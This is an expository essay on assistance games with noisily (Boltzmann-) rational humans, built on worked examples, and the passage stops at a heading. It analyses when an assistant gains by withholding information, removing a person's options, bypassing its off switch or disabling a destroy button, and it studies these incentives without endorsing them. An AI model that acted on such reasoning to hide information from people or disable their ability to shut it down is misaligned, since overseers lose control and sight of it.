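# Boltzmann-Rational Human Models and Assistants' Incentives to Filter Options and Information

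## Assistance games and the noisily rational human

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and an AI assistant working together on the person's goals. Because the two share one objective, the assistant has nothing of its own to gain by steering her. It may still calculate that she will do better with less information or fewer options, depending on how it models her. In a common model, called Boltzmann rationality, she knows which option is better and by how much but sometimes picks the wrong one, and she does so more often when the options are close in value.

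*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) proves that Boltzmann-rational choice can give a perfectly well-meaning assistant a reason to withhold information. In the paper's example, a short summary page serves someone at a command line slightly better than the full manual does. Removing options can also help a Boltzmann-rational person. This is puzzling because someone who chose perfectly could ignore whatever she did not need. "Filtering" here covers both removing options and withholding observations. Removing an option makes it impossible for the person to choose it. Withholding observations means giving her a less informative signal when the assistant could have given her a more informative one with the same other effects.

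### One reward, known to one player

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave an influential definition of the assistance game. (Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring what someone wants from what she does.) A human H and an assistant A act in a world with state s. At each step, both see s, act, and receive the same reward R, which depends on s, their two actions and parameters θ that represent H's preferences. H knows θ, but A starts with only a probability distribution over θ and has to learn the rest from H's behaviour.

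In one of their examples, H makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ = 0.52, a slight preference for paperclips. If only her own items counted, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But suppose the robot initially considers every θ equally likely and assumes she is maximising the value of her own two items. If she makes two paperclips, it will conclude that θ is between 0.5 and 1, with an average of 0.75, and make 90 paperclips, which are worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, and the robot infers that she has almost no preference, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.04 on her own items and gains 3.2 on the robot's. Because they share a reward, she has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason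 to learn, even though the rules of the game don't mention teaching or learning.

A policy, written π, is a player's rule for choosing an action based on what she has seen so far. An optimal policy pair earns the highest expected total reward of any pair, as if H and A could coordinate everything in advance. The paperclip code above is an example. A best response is the best policy for one player when the other's policy is fixed. The assistant needs a best response when the person has known habits and will not change them to suit it.

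For years, researchers solved only assistance games with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant for a building game in Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals. Real players needed significantly fewer actions to finish a house with its help, and rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper. In theoretical work, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) studies games in which the human and the robot take turns, and *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for learning near-optimal policies over repeated interactions.

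In the 2016 definition, both players see the whole state of the world. A person who asks an AI system to search the web or run code for her rarely sees all of it. Emmons and colleagues therefore study the partially observable assistance game (POAG), in which H receives an observation o^H and A receives an observation o^A, and either may reveal only part of the state. Each player's observation depends on the new state and on both players' actions, so A can withhold information by acting on what H sees. Option removal can arise even in a fully observed game, as long as A has some control over what H is able to do.

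Finding an optimal policy pair in a POAG is extremely hard in general (NEXP-hard). Most of the results therefore describe what an optimal assistant would do, and a real assistant may fall well short of that.

### The Boltzmann formula

A Boltzmann-rational person chooses option a with probability

P(a) = exp(β × U(a)) / Σ exp(β × U(b)),

where the sum runs over every option b on the menu and U is expected utility. Economists call the same rule logit choice, and computer scientists often call it softmax. The rationality parameter β sets how sharply choice follows utility. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes ever closer to always choosing the best.

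Take a choice between an option worth 1 and an option worth 0. At β = 1 the better option has weight exp(1) = 2.72 and the worse one has weight exp(0) = 1, so she picks the better one with probability 2.72 / 3.72, or about 0.73. Other values of β work the same way:

| β | Weight on the better option (the worse one has weight 1) | Probability of choosing the better option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
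| 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 20.09 | 0.95 |

Since the payoffs are 1 and 0, the last column is also her expected utility.

With two options, the formula simplifies to 1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap)), where the gap is the difference in expected utility between the options as she sees it when she chooses. Only the product of β and the gap matters, so a value of β is meaningful only relative to the units of utility. Someone with β = 1 who faces a gap of 3 is right 95% of the time, as is someone with β = 3 who faces a gap of 1. Her mistakes become rarer as the gap grows. An assistant that cannot change β can still change the gaps by choosing what information to show her and which options to leave available.

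In Emmons and colleagues' POAG, this person correctly calculates expected future reward, given the assistant's policy and everything she has observed. The noise affects only her choice of action.

### Where the formula came from

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce started from the axiom that the odds of choosing one option over another should stay the same when other options are added, as McFadden (1976) explains in *Quantal Choice Analysis*. This axiom implies that every option has a positive weight and that a person chooses each one with probability proportional to its weight. Writing the weights as exp(β × U) gives the Boltzmann formula.

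The economist Gerard Debreu pointed out an awkward consequence of the axiom in 1960. Suppose people are evenly split between a pony and a bicycle, and someone adds a second bicycle that differs only in colour. One would expect the pony to keep about half the choices, but the formula gives each of the three options a third because it depends only on their utilities, not on how similar they are.

Daniel McFadden derived the formula differently, in a paper he circulated as *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972) and published the next year. In his model everyone picks the option with the highest utility, but part of that utility is peculiar to the individual and the analyst cannot observe it. If these hidden parts are independent and all follow the same bell-like Gumbel (type-I extreme-value) distribution, the frequencies of choice across a population match the formula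 exactly. McFadden adds that no other distribution gives this result when the hidden parts are independent and identically distributed. β is then inversely proportional to their spread. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains in *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000) that psychologists in Luce's tradition took individual choice to be random in itself, while McFadden treated it as deterministic and attributed the randomness to the analyst's ignorance. The same equation may therefore describe either a person who errs or a person whose tastes the observer cannot fully see.

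A third derivation uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. Suppose one knows only how much utility a person achieves on average. Among all the ways of choosing that achieve this average, take the one with the highest entropy, on the grounds that it assumes nothing further about her. To find it, maximise −Σ p(a) log p(a) while holding Σ p(a) U(a) at the known average and Σ p(a) at 1. Setting the derivative with respect to p(a) to zero gives

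−log p(a) − 1 + β × U(a) + λ = 0,

where β and λ are the multipliers that enforce the two conditions. Solving for p(a) makes it proportional to exp(β × U(a)), which is the Boltzmann formula again.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, interpret this derivation psychologically. They model the person as a satisficer, who settles for an option that falls short of the best by ε on average. A larger ε means a smaller β. In the choice between options worth 1 and 0, an average shortfall of 0.27 corresponds to β = 1 and a shortfall of 0.05 to β = 3.

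### Why reward learning adopted it

People behave inconsistently, which makes it hard for a machine to learn a person's goals from her behaviour. For example, a robot might have to infer whether someone prefers tea to coffee, where her favourite is worth 1 to her and the other drink 0. It observes her take tea twice and coffee once. If the robot assumes that she always picks her favourite, these choices have zero probability under both hypotheses, and it can't infer anything from them. Under the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, they have probability 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.27 if she prefers tea and 0.27 × 0.27 × 0.73 if she prefers coffee. The ratio is 2.72 to 1, so by Bayes' rule, a robot that began by giving equal probability to each hypothesis now gives 73% to tea.

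Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), used the maximum-entropy approach to learn route preferences from real driving data, which they describe as "inherently noisy and imperfect". Jeon and colleagues showed that a robot can treat a comparison between two plans, a demonstration, a shove to its arm or a press of its off switch as a noisy choice from some set of options, and learn from all of them with one equation. Tan, Carroll and colleagues, in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), call Boltzmann rationality the most common model of noisy choice in machine learning and AI alignment, but argue that the field should look for alternatives.

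All of this work uses the formula to infer a person's preferences from a choice she has already made. In an assistance game, the assistant also needs the formula for planning, because it has to predict what she will do in situations that the assistant helps to create. The original treatment of optimal policy pairs assumed a rational human, and *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a solution method that relaxes this assumption. The noise term mostly makes the assistant more cautious when it infers her preferences, but when it predicts her behavior, the same term forecasts her mistakes, and an assistant whose objective is for her to do well will look for ways to make them rarer.

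### More and less informative signals

We need a way to compare signals before we can say that an assistant withholds something. Emmons and colleagues use one that the statistician David Blackwell developed in the early 1950s. One signal is at least as informative as another if someone who had the first could produce the second from it by adding noise or discarding detail, without knowing the true state of the world. It is strictly more informative if the reverse is impossible.

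For example, suppose one test of whether two programs are compatible is right 90% of the time, and another is right 70% of the time. If we flip the better test's result with probability 0.25, it is right with probability 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70, so it behaves exactly like the worse test. No amount of flipping turns the worse test into the better one. Many pairs of signals can't be ranked, such as a thermometer and a rain gauge, because each provides information that can't be reconstructed from the other.

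An action by A is observation-interfering if A has another action that has the same effect on the world and on immediate reward but would give H a strictly more informative signal, whatever H does. The definition excludes turning off logging to make a program run faster, because leaving logging on would slow the program down. "Withholding observations" means the same thing as "observation interference."

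Emmons and colleagues list some imperfections of the definition in an appendix, including that it ignores what H already knows. If she has seen which version of Linux her machine runs, and the version cannot change, then blocking a second look may count as interference even though she loses nothing. They consider this minor because none of their examples of interference depends on it. Still, the term describes a signal and does not establish that anyone is worse off.

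### Interference and deception

Emmons and colleagues also give an example in which the assistant installs software on a remote machine. The installation succeeds half the time. The assistant can leave logging off, so H sees nothing, or turn it on, so she sees whether the installation worked. She then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth +1 if the software is there and −2 if it is not. Doing nothing is worth 0.

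Suppose the assistant always leaves logging off, and H knows this. When she sees a blank screen, she believes that the installation worked with probability one half. Her belief is calibrated, meaning that over many such cases the installation worked about half the time. Emmons and colleagues prove that a human who knows the rules of the game and the assistant's policy can form calibrated beliefs about the world, even when the assistant interferes with what she sees. H is less certain than she might have been, but the assistant has not misled her, which is why they write of interference rather than deception.

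The result still holds if H doesn't know the policy exactly, as long as she starts from a calibrated estimate of which policies are likely. But if she wrongly assumes that the assistant always reports failures, she will take a blank screen to mean success, run the experiment every time, and lose 0.5 on average. People who use AI products seldom know much about the policy behind them, so real deployments may well fail to meet the condition under which the gentler word applies.

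Emmons and colleagues identify three incentives for interference: the human's noisy choices, the chance to pass on something that only the assistant knows, and the chance to set up a choice so that the human's answer reveals her preferences. They define interference for whole policies as well as single actions, because someone who knows the assistant's policy can learn from the pattern of what it hides.

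### The baseline that noise upsets

For a single person who chooses optimally, extra information never does harm. In the software example with logging off, running the experiment is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5 on average, so she does nothing and gets 0. With logging on, she runs it only after a success and gets 0.5 on average. If the log had contained nothing useful, she could have ignored it. An extra option is harmless too, because she can ignore it as well.

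With two players, the result is less obvious because each may read meaning into what the other does. Emmons and colleagues show in Theorem 4.2 that the baseline still holds if the assistant has no private information, meaning that H could work out everything A observes from her own observations. Any such POAG has an optimal policy pair in which the assistant never takes an observation-interfering action, though other optimal pairs may include interference.

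The proof starts with any optimal pair of policies in which neither player randomises. Such a pair always exists in a game with one shared reward and perfect memory. The proof then replaces each interfering action in A's policy with the more informative action that has the same effects. By the definition of "more informative", H can privately add noise to the new signal to reproduce the original one, then act on the result as she would have acted originally. Her behaviour has the same probabilities as before and the world unfolds in the same way, so the new pair earns the same reward and must also be optimal.

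The condition on private information matters because H has to know when a swap has taken place. She can know this if she can work out everything A has observed and A's policy involves no randomness. When the recipe is random, she must also remember the results of her earlier draws, but policies in this framework can't keep private notes. Emmons and colleagues solve this by showing that any policy with such notes has an equivalent without them.

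The substitution requires a human who can act as though she had observed less, which a Boltzmann-rational human cannot do. Her probability of choosing each action depends on its expected utility given everything she has observed. New information changes the gaps between those utilities, and therefore her error rate, even when she would have done better without it.

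## Why an assistant would remove options

A Boltzmann-rational person cannot ignore an option, just as she cannot ignore a piece of information. She has a positive probability of choosing every available option, however bad it is. An assistant that removes an option therefore prevents her from choosing it by mistake. Whether she benefits depends on what she chooses instead.

### Options worse than the average

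Let p(a) be the probability that she chooses option a under the Boltzmann formula. Her expected utility from the whole menu is

V = Σ p(a) × U(a).

Now remove one option, x. The weights of the others don't change, so they keep their odds relative to one another and divide up the probability that x used to have. Her expected utility becomes

V′ = (V − p(x) × U(x)) / (1 − p(x)).

Subtracting V and tidying up gives

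V′ − V = p(x) / (1 − p(x)) × (V − U(x)).

The first factor is always positive, so removing x helps her exactly when U(x) is below V, the utility she gets on average from the current menu. This can be true even when x is not a bad option.

Take three options worth 2, 1 and 0, with β = 1. Their weights are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which gives the first row of this table:

| Menu | Probability of each option | Expected utility |
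|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 1.575 |
| 2, 1 | 0.731, 0.269 | 1.731 |
| 2, 0 | 0.881, 0.119 | 1.762 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |

Both of the lesser options are worth less than her average of 1.575, so she would gain from losing either. She would gain slightly more from losing the middle one. It is only 1 worse than the best option, while the worst is 2 worse, but she picks it almost three times as often. In general, a single rival worth g less than the best option lowers her average by g / (1 + exp(β × g)). This loss is largest when g is about 1.28/β, because a closer rival is only slightly worse than the best option and she rarely picks a more distant one.

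When options differ in value, the worst is always below the average, so removing it raises the person's expected utility. For any finite β, an assistant that knows the utilities can keep doing this until only the best option is left. A person with β = 5 who chooses between options worth 1 and 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time, but an assistant that cares only about her expected utility will still remove the worse one to gain 0.007. Even a small penalty for intervening, or a small value that she places on choosing for herself, could outweigh that gain, but the basic model includes neither.

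### When the assistant is unsure what she wants

That calculation hands the assistant the very thing that an assistance game withholds from it, which is knowledge of her preferences. Suppose again that one option is worth 1 to her and the other 0, but the assistant doesn't know which is which. It believes with confidence c that she prefers the first. If it removes the second option, she gets 1 with probability c. If it leaves both, she picks the right one with probability σ(β), where σ(x) is short for 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). The assistant should decide for her only if

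c > σ(β).

The assistant must be more than 62% sure which option is better at β = 0.5, 73% at β = 1, and 95% at β = 3. If the gap between the options is g instead of 1, both sides of the comparison scale with g and the threshold becomes σ(β × g). With β = 1, the assistant may take over a choice with a gap of 1 when it is 75% sure, but it must be more than 95% sure for a gap of 3. It should leave important decisions to her more readily than trivial ones, because she makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake.

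This protection disappears as the assistant learns. The robot that infers from a person's orders whether she prefers tea to coffee starts from even odds. Each order of tea multiplies the odds that she prefers tea by exp(β), and each order of coffee divides them by exp(β). Once she has ordered tea one more time than coffee, the robot's confidence that she prefers tea is σ(β), which equals her accuracy. Once she has ordered tea two more times than coffee, its confidence is σ(2β). At β = 1, that is 88%, while her accuracy is 73%. With this two-order lead, a robot that looks only at the next drink should stop asking and bring tea, whatever the value of β.

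A robot that looked further ahead would have a reason to wait longer before removing options. Someone who has no choice provides no more evidence, so the robot could never find out that it had guessed wrong or that her tastes had changed. But relying on uncertainty to keep an assistant deferential is still a problem, because a good learner doesn't stay uncertain for long, at least about simple and stable preferences.

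### The off switch

An off switch is also an option that a person may misuse. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can take an action worth U to the human, where switching the robot off is worth 0. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once and bypass the switch, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or press the switch.

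If the human always chooses correctly, waiting for her decision is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, because she will let good actions through and stop bad ones. Her decision gives the robot information about U, and the argument has the same form as the theorem that information never harms a single optimal chooser. But a robot that is certain of U has nothing to learn from her, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that it should wait only if she is perfectly rational. A robot that doesn't wait removes her control over it, much as an assistant that offers a menu of one removes her other options.

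They then let her make Boltzmann errors, so that she approves the action with probability σ(β × U). (Their own β runs the other way, with 0 for a perfectly rational human.) A small example shows what the robot has to weigh. It is 90% sure that its action is worth 1, and β = 1. If the action would otherwise be worth −1, then acting at once is worth

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.80,

while waiting is worth

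0.9 × 0.731 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.269 × (−1) = 0.63.

The robot should bypass the switch. Suppose instead that the bad outcome is worth −5. Acting at once is then worth only 0.40, while waiting is worth 0.65 because the human would let an action that bad through less than 1% of the time. The robot should now wait, even though it is just as confident as before and she is just as likely to block a good action by mistake. Comparing the robot's confidence with the human's accuracy works when the good and bad outcomes are equally large. When there is a small chance of disaster, an off switch can be worth keeping even if the person who controls it is rather unreliable.

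For a robot whose belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive an exact formula. The advantage of waiting over the better of the other two choices is

Δ = s² × E[slope] − |μ| × P(correction).

The slope is how fast her probability of approving the action rises with U, and a correction is when she overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because her corrections depend on U. The second is what it would expect to lose if they came at random. With μ = 1 and β = 1, acting at once is worth 1. Waiting is worth about 0.87 if s = 1, so the more certain robot disables the switch, and about 1.21 if s = 2, so the less certain robot leaves it alone.

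Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. But an overconfident robot would apply the same reasoning to a competent adult. Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In the paper's simulations, the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has, and extra deference reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from.

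Later work supports the connection between certainty and disabling the switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) finds that a robot has less incentive to let an irrational human switch it off if it is too certain of what she wants. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the robot estimates the human's utilities from a signal she sends. When she is boundedly rational, the robot leaves its switch enabled only if it has some uncertainty about those utilities.

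### A government that chooses the menu

Economists had arrived at the single-option menu years earlier, with a government rather than an assistant limiting the options. Sheshinski (2003), *Bounded Rationality and Socially Optimal Limits on Choice in a Self-Selection Model*, applies Luce's model of choice to retirement. The paper began as a draft dated January 2000, which Sheshinski revised in November 2002, and it credits James Mirrlees with raising the question in 1987.

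Sheshinski's government must offer the same menu to many people whose tastes differ in ways it can't observe. For the arithmetic, this is the same problem as helping one person whose tastes are unknown. He shows that adding an option x to a menu changes average welfare by the average, across the population, of

p(x) × (U(x) − V),

where p(x) is each person's probability of choosing x once it is available, and V is what that person expects from the menu without it. This is the below-average rule with many people in it. Those who like x choose it more often and therefore count for more, so an option can earn its place on the menu even if most people would be better off without it.

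The confidence threshold comes out of the same expression. Suppose that a fraction c of the population prefers A to B by 1, the rest prefer B to A by 1, and the government currently offers only A. Adding B changes average welfare by

(1 − c) × σ(β) − c × (1 − σ(β)) = σ(β) − c,

which is positive when people's accuracy exceeds the share who prefer A.

Sheshinski wanted to know how much irrationality it takes to justify removing all choice. If everyone chooses at random (β = 0), the government does best to offer only the option with the highest average value across the population. Because welfare changes smoothly with β, offering a single option remains best for some range of β above 0. If people choose accurately enough, a wider menu is better because it can suit different tastes.

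In his retirement model, each worker produces one unit of output. The government sets one level of consumption for workers and another for retired people, and funds both from the workers' output. Utility is the logarithm of consumption, minus a penalty for working if the person dislikes it. In one example, half the population doesn't mind working and the other half loses 1.5 units of utility by working. If everyone chooses perfectly, average welfare is −0.69. If the government abolishes retirement, everybody works and consumes one unit, and average welfare is −0.75.

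The two policies do equally well when β is about 7. At that value, 98% of the people who don't mind working choose to work, and only 1% of those who dislike it do. If people make any more errors, the government should abolish retirement. Sheshinski concludes that offering no choice becomes optimal at "surprisingly low levels of non-rationality".

The result looks less surprising given that even perfect choosers gain only 0.06 from having the choice in this example, so a few mistakes can cancel the benefit. When Sheshinski raises the disutility of working to 2 for those who dislike it, the choice is worth 0.31 to perfect choosers. The two policies then tie at a β of about 1.5, where 81% of the first group and 18% of the second choose to work. Changing the relative size of the groups makes little difference. With two-thirds of the population happy to work, the policies tie at a β of about 6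 in the original example and about 2 in the modified one.

Much of the benefit also comes from higher output rather than from protecting people from their own mistakes. Sheshinski points out that when everyone has to work, there is more output to share, and that this is what makes removing the option worthwhile. In the first example at β = 7, abolishing retirement raises the expected utility of those who don't mind working from about −0.49 to 0, and lowers that of those who dislike it from about −1.03 to −1.5. The second group was already choosing correctly 99% of the time. An assistant that helps one person with her own affairs has no shared budget to balance, so the striking percentages don't apply to it, although the general argument does.

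Sheshinski also mentions Debreu's objection that Luce's model ignores how similar the options are, and suggests that a government could use this property to give extra weight to a desirable default. Under the formula, if someone with β = 1 faces options worth 1 and 0, listing the good option twice raises her expected utility from 0.73 to 0.84. A duplicate would probably not help a real person choose much better. Similarly, if a menu contains two nearly identical bad options, removing one eliminates many of her mistakes under the formula, but a real person may just choose the remaining bad option instead.

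The below-average rule requires only Luce's axiom that when an option is removed, the remaining ones keep their relative odds, so it doesn't depend on the exponential form of the Boltzmann weights. Sheshinski has since returned to optimal menus with the economist Charles Manski, looking at other patterns of error.

### A menu for someone whose goals are unknown

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) propose an assistant that tries to preserve and increase a person's power, which they define as her ability to achieve any of a wide range of goals she might have. The assistant neither knows her actual goals nor forms beliefs about them. Heitzig and Potham argue that human goals change and that observers can't reliably identify them. The assistant still needs a model of how she would behave under each possible goal, and the Boltzmann formula can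 supply one.

For each possible goal g, let C(g) be the probability that she would achieve it if she wanted it. (The full definition also discounts goals that take longer to achieve.) Her power, in bits, is

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

where the sum runs over all possible goals. If she can achieve any one of k goals with certainty, her power is log₂ k.

The exponent ζ must be greater than 1, and larger values penalise unreliability more heavily. For example, suppose one person can achieve one goal for certain, and another can pursue either of two goals but would succeed only half the time. With ζ = 1, the sum would be 1 for both. With ζ = 2, it is 1 for the first person and 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 for the second, so the assistant regards the first as more powerful.

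Now let the assistant choose how many options to offer, where each option achieves a different goal. Whatever her goal is, one option is worth 1 to her and the other k − 1 are worth 0, so she picks the right one with probability

C = exp(β) / (exp(β) + k − 1).

Adding an option gives her one more goal that she could achieve, but makes her less likely to achieve any particular one. The assistant maximises log(k × C^ζ). Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives

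1/k = ζ / (exp(β) + k − 1),

and therefore

k = (exp(β) − 1) / (ζ − 1).

Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2. Part of their reasoning is a symmetry. If she fully controls which of k outcomes occurs, her power is log₂ k. If chance controls everything and each outcome is equally likely, her power is (1 − ζ) × log₂ k, which is exactly the negative of the first figure when ζ = 2. The best menu size then depends on β as follows:

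| β | Best menu size at ζ = 2 | Best menu size at ζ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 19.1 | 9.5 |

A menu must have a whole number of options, so someone with β = 1 would get two at ζ = 2. A single option is best only if β is below about 0.88. This assistant would leave the person with β = 3 19 options, whereas the assistant that knows her utilities would leave her one.

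The assistant's ignorance explains why the menu is much longer than one option, but not why it stops at 19. Suppose an ordinary assistance-game assistant thinks the human has one of n equally likely goals, and wants only to maximise the chance that she achieves it. A menu of k options contains the one she wants with probability k/n, and she then picks it with probability C. The product always rises with k, so this assistant would never shorten the menu. With 20 possible goals and β = 2, she gets what she wants 28% of the time from the full menu and 18% of the time from a menu of six. An assistant following Heitzig and Potham's rule would still offer six, because it prefers that she be able to achieve a few goals fairly reliably rather than many unreliably. Some people would make the same trade, but the designer introduces this value judgement through ζ, and Boltzmann error alone doesn't require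 it.

Heitzig and Potham also apply their measure to an off switch. In their example, a person's baseline power is greater while a robot is helping her. The robot can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button. Each working button adds one bit to her power, since it doubles the number of outcomes she can choose between. The robot assumes that she will press each button at some fixed rate whenever she can. In most cases it keeps the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because pausing only interrupts its help, while destruction ends it permanently. Suppose she has 100 bits of power with its help and 90 without, and there is a real chance that she would destroy it. The robot then leaves the pause button enabled only if the probability that she presses it at each step is less than about 1 in 11.

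If a person presses a button at a fixed rate, her pressing it is not evidence that she has a reason to. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already found that a robot gains nothing by waiting for such a person, because her decision is unrelated to U. In Heitzig and Potham's model, the button still has some value, because having the option counts as power in itself. These results all come from small theoretical examples, and Heitzig and Potham say that tests with real people are still needed.

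### Noise and what the assistant knows

An assistant may remove an option because the human is likely to choose it by mistake, or because the assistant knows something about it that she doesn't. Emmons and colleagues simulated a case where both reasons apply. There are five products, each with two qualities drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and a product's utility is the sum of the two. The human sees only the first quality of each product, and the assistant sees only the second quality of some of them. The assistant hides a fixed number of products, from none to four, and the human then makes a Boltzmann choice based on what she can see. The simulation used 30,000 trials for each setting, with β varied from 0.01 to 100 and the number of products the assistant could inspect varied from 0 to 5.

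Hiding a product in this game amounts to removing an option, although Emmons and colleagues present it as interference with the human's observations. She sees a value of minus infinity for a hidden product, which gives it a weight of exp(−∞) = 0, so she can never choose it. In their proof, they treat the assistant as selecting the menu she chooses from. The assistant's best strategy is to hide the products with the lowest second quality, counting that quality as 0.5 for any product it hasn't inspected.

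One can work out the extreme cases by hand. Suppose that the assistant has inspected two products and that she chooses at random. The first quality of her choice then averages 0.5 whatever the menu. If the assistant hides nothing, the second quality also averages 0.5, for a total of 1.00. If it hides four products, it keeps the one with the highest second quality, assuming 0.5 for any product it hasn't inspected. A quarter of the time, both inspected products fall below 0.5 and it keeps an uninspected one. Otherwise it keeps the better of the two, whose second quality averages 0.778. The second quality therefore averages 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.778 = 0.708, for a total of 1.21.

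If β is very high, she always picks the visible product with the best first quality. The highest of m random numbers between 0 and 1 averages m/(m + 1), so with all five visible she gets 5/6 + 0.5 = 1.33. If the assistant hides the product with the lowest second quality, the other four have an average second quality of 0.552, and she gets 4/5 + 0.552 = 1.35. Hiding more products costs her more in choice than it gains from the assistant's knowledge. The remaining cases follow in the same way:

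| Products hidden | Random chooser, two inspected | Sharp chooser, two inspected | Random chooser, none inspected | Sharp chooser, none inspected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.29 | 1.00 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Hiding options gains the assistant at most 0.02 when it has some knowledge and she makes no errors, and nothing when she chooses at random and it knows nothing. When she chooses at random and the assistant has some knowledge, the gain is 0.21. In this game, noise mainly makes the assistant's knowledge more valuable, because a random chooser doesn't use her own. In the simulation, too, hiding never helps an assistant that has inspected no products. But at β = 0.01, an assistant that has inspected only two does best to hide four of the five, in effect choosing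 for her, even though she can see something about all of them.

An assistant needs some idea of which options are bad to justify removing any, though it doesn't need to know more than the person choosing. With the menu of 2, 1 and 0, the assistant knew as much as she did, including which options were below average for her, so noise in her choices was enough to justify removing those. In the product game, the assistant never sees the quality that she sees, so without any inspections of its own it has no grounds for hiding one product rather than another.

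Knowledge can also be a reason to bypass a person who makes no mistakes at all. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which an assistant has code that will delete some files. The human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is of the old or the new type. Each combination is equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

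| Her system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always asks her first, she should refuse on version 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth +2, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, so taking some decisions away from her helps even though she is perfectly rational.

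Garber and colleagues prove that this reason disappears if she knows everything the assistant knows, since the assistant can then always defer to her. But in some games, giving her only some of the information she lacks, or giving the assistant less information, makes the best assistant defer to her less often.

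## Why an assistant would withhold observations

An assistant can reduce a person's mistakes by withholding information, while leaving all her options open. A Boltzmann-rational person makes more mistakes when her options seem closer in utility, and how close they seem depends on what she knows. If a fact would make the better option look only slightly better, she may choose that option more often if she doesn't know the fact.

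### Two command flags

In an example from Emmons and colleagues, H must choose one of two flags (settings typed after a command's name) for a terminal command. The worse flag is worth 0 to her, and the better one is worth 7 or 1 with equal probability. Each flag is equally likely to be the better one. Before she chooses, the assistant opens one of two help pages for her. The full manual (man) gives the exact value of both flags. The short summary (tldr) shows which flag is better, but not by how much.

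Opening the summary counts as withholding observations because anyone who had read the manual could write the summary, and the choice of page affects only what H sees. The assistant observes only what H observes, so neither player has private information.

Without any page, each flag would be worth 2 to her on average, and she would choose at random and get 2. With the summary, the better flag is worth 4 on average. If β = 1, her expected utility is

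4 × σ(4) = 4 × 0.982 = 3.928.

With the manual, she faces a gap of 7 half the time and a gap of 1 the other half, so she gets

0.5 × 7 × σ(7) + 0.5 × 1 × σ(1) = 0.5 × 6.994 + 0.5 × 0.731 = 3.862.

The assistant should therefore open the summary. Someone who never erred would get 4 with either page, so the difference of 0.066 comes entirely from H's mistakes:

| At stake | Error rate with manual | Error rate with summary | Average loss with manual | Average loss with summary |
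|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.09% | 1.8% | 0.006 | 0.126 |
| 1 | 26.9% | 1.8% | 0.269 | 0.018 |
| Both cases, averaged | 13.5% | 1.8% | 0.138 | 0.072 |

With the summary, every decision appears to have a gap of 4, so she errs 1.8% of the time whatever the true gap is. The manual almost eliminates her mistakes when the gap is 7, but she made few of those with the summary. When the gap is only 1, the manual makes her less careful, and she picks the wrong flag more than a quarter of the time. Each of those mistakes loses her only 1, but they are frequent enough to outweigh the benefit. If she erred at the same rate whatever the gap, the summary and the manual would be worth exactly the same to her.

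This is consistent with Blackwell's theorem, which says that any Bayesian decision maker "can achieve" at least as much expected utility with the more informative of two signals (*Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources*, 2026). H updates her beliefs correctly and could get 4 from the manual, but she falls short of that because her choice is noisy even when her beliefs are perfect.

The summary doesn't deceive her either. She correctly believes that the better flag is worth 4 on average. But the summary helps her only because she can't tell when little is at stake. Half the time only 1 is at stake, and she chooses as carefully as if it were 4.

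### The length of the manual

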